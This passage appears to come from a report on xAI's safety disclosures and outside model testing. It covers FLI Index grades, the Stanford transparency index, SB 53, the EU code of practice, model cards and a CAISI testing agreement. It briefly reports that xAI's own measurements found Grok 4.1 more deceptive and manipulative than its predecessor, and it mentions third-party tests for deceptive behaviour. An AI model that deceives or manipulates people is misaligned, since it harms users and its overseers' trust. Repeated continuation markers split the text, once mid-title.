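FLI also campaigns on AI policy, and some of its indicators reflect this. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. One Information Sharing indicator is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another covers the company's position on AI safety regulation. A company that disagrees with FLI about policy can therefore lose marks however well it tests its models. That is a fair objection to the overall grade, but it has little bearing on xAI's Risk Assessment grade, because both indicators belong to a different domain.

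Reviewers' freedom to choose weights is a problem in every domain. FLI concedes that this freedom is in tension with consistency between reviewers, and that their backgrounds shape their judgments. The freedom also makes small differences hard to interpret. The 0.32 difference between xAI and Z.ai could reflect a shared view of the companies' outside testing, or one reviewer's strong feelings about censorship.

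The Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI, selected and helped to run the tests FLI used for Current Harms. This is also a possible conflict of interest, in xAI's favour, but xAI came last in that domain, so there is no sign that the connection helped it.

### Other ratings of xAI's transparency

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute consulted SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch on 3 October 2025, ten days before it sent out the autumn survey, so the information it took from them could not reflect xAI's answer about Grok 4.

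SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's ratings are not fully independent of the Index. FLI used SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, though its own panel did the scoring, and it used AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research for its Existential Safety domain. If xAI scores poorly in all three, that is partly because the raters are looking at the same evidence. An article in AI Lab Watch's newsletter called xAI's safety framework "dreadful". FLI later judged that the framework set some numerical thresholds but covered too few risks, and that the thresholds did not clearly affect release decisions.

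*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford and several other universities, bears more directly on xAI's unnamed testers because it rates what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. xAI got 14 points, tying with the image-generation company Midjourney for last place. The average was about 41.

Five of the 100 indicators concern risks, and xAI earned no points on them. For two of the five, a company must disclose which external organisations evaluated its model before release and which parties it contracted to evaluate the model's risks. According to Wan and colleagues, five companies disclosed their contracted evaluators: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI were among those that did not.

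However, they assessed Grok 3, and xAI said in the summer survey that it had no pre-release testers of that model to name. The score is evidence of how little xAI disclosed about risks in the first half of 2025, but it isn't an independent assessment of the Grok 4 tests.

xAI did not submit a report on its practices to the Stanford project, which asked for them at about the same time as FLI was running its summer survey. The researchers had to compile one from public sources. That alone doesn't explain the zero for risks, because Anthropic did not submit a report either and still earned three of the five points from what it had already published. Wan and colleagues then sent every company its draft scores and invited corrections. Scores rose by almost ten points on average at this stage, so companies had a real chance to challenge mistakes.

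The two Stanford indicators require a company to disclose who its evaluators were, whereas FLI's reviewers could give xAI partial credit for tests by unnamed organisations. However, the Stanford researchers generally award a point when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as the company is clear about that obligation. If xAI didn't name its Grok 4 testers because of confidentiality agreements, disclosing those agreements might have been enough to earn credit.

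## Since December 2025: the missing survey response and new disclosure rules

FLI emailed its next company survey on 20 April 2026. xAI could have used it to name the organisations that tested Grok 4, or to describe how outsiders had tested a newer model, but did not return it. FLI's July 2026 Index therefore contains less about outside testing at xAI than the December edition did.

### xAI's fall in the July 2026 Index

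Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the survey, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the French developer Mistral, a newcomer to the Index, did not. According to the Future of Life Institute, this was the first time since the first edition that xAI had failed to submit one. The institute gives no reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes an objection to the Index from Mistral but includes no comment from xAI.

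xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F, and it dropped from fourth place out of eight companies to seventh out of nine. The table compares it with the four companies that scored closest to it in December.

| Company | Returned autumn 2025 survey | Returned 2026 survey | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | No | 1.17 → 0.65 | D → D- | C → D |
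| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 → 0.47 | D → F | C- → D- |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | 1.12 → 0.88 | D+ → F | C- → D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 → 0.87 | D → F | D+ → D |
| Meta | No | Yes | 1.10 → 1.32 | D → D+ | D- → D+ |

The missing survey can't fully explain xAI's fall. DeepSeek, which didn't return a survey either time, lost slightly more points than xAI, and Z.ai lost points despite returning both surveys.

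Returning the survey is one of ten indicators under Information Sharing. xAI's score in that domain fell from 2.20 to a D, which covers roughly 1.0 to 1.3, judging by the published scores. That drop therefore took between 0.15 and 0.20 off xAI's overall score, which fell by 0.52. Even if the missing survey response caused the entire drop in Information Sharing, most of the overall loss came from other domains.

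The missing survey response may have affected other domains too, such as Governance & Accountability, where xAI fell from a D to an F. That domain includes whistleblowing, the subject of sixteen survey questions. FLI's reviewers gave credit for whistleblowing policies that companies had described only in the survey, and xAI submitted no new answers.

Reviewers also faulted xAI over reports, unrelated to the survey, that people had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale and to "nudify" people, including minors. FLI had added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use. But xAI already had an F in that domain, with a score of 0.57, so a worse result there could have lowered its overall score by at most 0.1.

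### What FLI recorded about outside testing

FLI's staff assessed Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025. On the grading sheet, xAI's entry for external pre-deployment testing is "Not specified in the system card." The entry does not include xAI's autumn answers about Grok 4. FLI had a reason to leave them out, since it assesses each company's current flagship model. As a result, the reviewers had no claim about xAI's outside testing to evaluate when they graded it in June.

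"Not specified" doesn't mean that a company commissioned no outside tests. The grading sheet does record that for Z.ai, which had named a tester for GLM-4.6 in the autumn but ticked "No" for its newer model, GLM-5. Z.ai then got an F for Risk Assessment, while xAI, which had told FLI nothing, got a D-. xAI had published results of its own dangerous-capability evaluations for Grok 4.1, and Z.ai had published none for GLM-5, so the difference in grades doesn't mean that the reviewers rewarded silence.

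Meta is a better comparison because it had the same Risk Assessment score as xAI in December. In 2026 it told FLI that outsiders had tested its Muse Spark model with helpful-only or base model access and had finished before broad internal deployment. xAI had reported much the same terms for Grok 4, but Meta also named eight testers, including Apollo Research, which looked for deceptive behaviour, and Irregular, which tested the model's hacking skills. Meta rose to a D+, but it had also published a detailed safety report on Muse Spark, so naming the testers can't fully explain the rise.

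The reviewers' complaints about xAI in this domain were about its own tests. One wrote that the tests had "gaping holes", including a lack of data on whether Grok could speed up AI research. FLI also cited weak methods for drawing out the model's capabilities and "concerning propensities". By xAI's own measurements, Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. But the grading sheet now credits xAI with testing versions of the model that were helpful-only or had their safeguards removed, where the December sheet had "Not Mentioned".

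In December, FLI advised xAI to allow more pre-deployment testing than it had for Grok 4. In July, FLI advised the company to build a substantial safety team, broaden its dangerous-capability evaluations and make its deployment decisions depend on the results, but did not mention outside testers in any of its recommendations to xAI.

### FLI's new questions about testers' ties

The earlier surveys left companies to decide for themselves what counted as a financial or governance tie. For 2026 FLI added a question asking companies to describe their relationship with each tester they had listed. It covers three things:

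- financial ties, such as payment for the work;
- governance ties, such as a shared board member;
- material commercial dependency, which would exist if a tester relied on the developer for much of its income.

FLI wanted to collect information about all outside testing, including tests by organisations with ties to the developer, and to judge independence separately. The change is incomplete because the first question, as published, still covers only organisations with no financial or governance ties. A company that reads it literally would leave out the testers whose ties FLI wants to know about.

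In response to the new question, OpenAI named eight outside organisations and reported no governance ties to six of them. For three of those six, METR and the US and UK government institutes, it also reported no financial ties or commercial dependency. It made neither claim about the other three, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. OpenAI did not mention the remaining two organisations, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, in its answer about ties. Google DeepMind, which pays its testers, wrote that it checks their independence beforehand and does not make payment depend on their conclusions. Anthropic and Meta left the question blank.

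xAI could have left it blank too, so returning the form would not have guaranteed an answer about who its testers were or whether it had paid them. It isn't even certain which model xAI would have described. The instructions ask about a company's most capable public model, but the list of models printed beside them still has Grok 4 for xAI. The companies that described outside tests did so for newer models than the ones on the list.

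### What the law asks in the United States

California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main reporting duty, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it for its reviewers, is that a large developer must issue a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

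That wording does not require developers to name their testers. A developer could presumably comply by writing that two outside organisations had tested its model for hacking skills. The public would still learn more from that than from xAI's survey answer about Grok 4, which gave neither the number of testers nor the subject of the tests.

SB 53's reporting duty doesn't apply to the original Grok 4, because the duty arises at release and xAI released the model almost six months before the law took effect. If xAI now released a substantially modified version, it would have to report on its assessments of that version, but it would not have to explain who had access to the original in June 2025.

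FLI lists matching provisions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay for the audit if payment does not depend on the outcome. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. However, the auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under its own safety framework, which is different from testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

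### What the EU code of practice asks

xAI has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to FLI's summary of Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A company can skip this only if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

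Signatories must also give these evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Access can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and its internal computations. Information can include relevant training data and the results of earlier tests.

The terms xAI reported for Grok 4 would meet part of this standard, since they included access to a helpful-only or base model and no logging. But xAI did not report giving anyone access to the model's internal computations. The Code also requires testers to be qualified and independent, and nobody can judge whether unidentified testers were.

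FLI's summary of the two appendices includes no requirement to publish the evaluators' names. Signatories to the Code report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers, so regulators could learn more than the public about who tested a Grok model.

The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a month after Grok 4 came out. The AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply, so xAI might eventually have to meet the obligations for Grok 4 if it still offers the model in Europe. Even then, it could presumably rely on a new evaluation, which would reveal nothing about who tested Grok 4 before its release.

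### What xAI has disclosed about later models

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, describes the company's pre-deployment testing as "largely similar" to what it had reported for Grok 4. FLI's staff did not take this to mean that outsiders had tested Grok 4.1, though a generous reader could, because the Grok 4 card had cited a third party's tests of that model's hacking skills.

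xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, is clearer. Its account of the release process says that xAI gave "third-party evaluators" an early snapshot of the model to test its refusal policy, but does not name them. The card appeared about eight weeks before FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but FLI did not record this in xAI's entry for outside testing because it assessed Grok 4.1.

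The work on Grok 4.20 also differs from what xAI described in the survey. Testing a refusal policy requires a version of the model that can refuse, not a helpful-only one. The Grok 4.20 statement is evidence that xAI used outside testers in 2026, but it does little to corroborate five weeks of helpful-only or base model access to Grok 4 the year before.

In the card for Grok 4.5, xAI refers to "third-party public benchmarks", which are tests that outsiders wrote and published. A developer can run them on its own model without involving those outsiders, so they don't count as external testing.

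SpaceXAI dated the Grok 4.6 card 12 August 2026, revised it five days later and listed the changes at the front, including corrected results on four tests. Such a list makes edits easier to notice and would have been useful a year earlier, when, according to AI Lab Watch, xAI removed a tester's name from the Grok 4 card. However, one entry in the Grok 4.6 list, "Clarity updates to prose and figures", could cover many kinds of change.

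xAI has also rewritten its safety framework. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it dated 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, the company lists third-party review among the ways it addresses risk. FLI's reviewers were not impressed by xAI's safeguards on paper. They found no audit or oversight body and nobody with clear authority to act when a model crosses a risk threshold.

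The reviewers could not consider xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, because FLI had already stopped collecting evidence. The framework lists events that may lead xAI to revisit a risk assessment, such as an updated model or a serious incident. xAI promises to document the results of any reassessment, which is a weaker commitment than publishing them.

The most concrete development is xAI's agreement with a named government tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and evaluates advanced AI models for the federal government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft that provide for evaluations before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and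 Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) dates the agreements to 5 May 2026 and reports that CAISI can also assess models after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

The access in xAI's agreement with CAISI resembles what xAI described to FLI, but xAI signed the agreement ten months after releasing Grok 4, so it isn't evidence that CAISI was among the earlier testers. CAISI could still examine Grok 4, but only as a post-release test.

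Because of the agreement, the public at least knows which organisation to ask about future models, but may not get the findings. OpenAI, which also works with CAISI, told FLI that some government testers prefer not to publish their full results.
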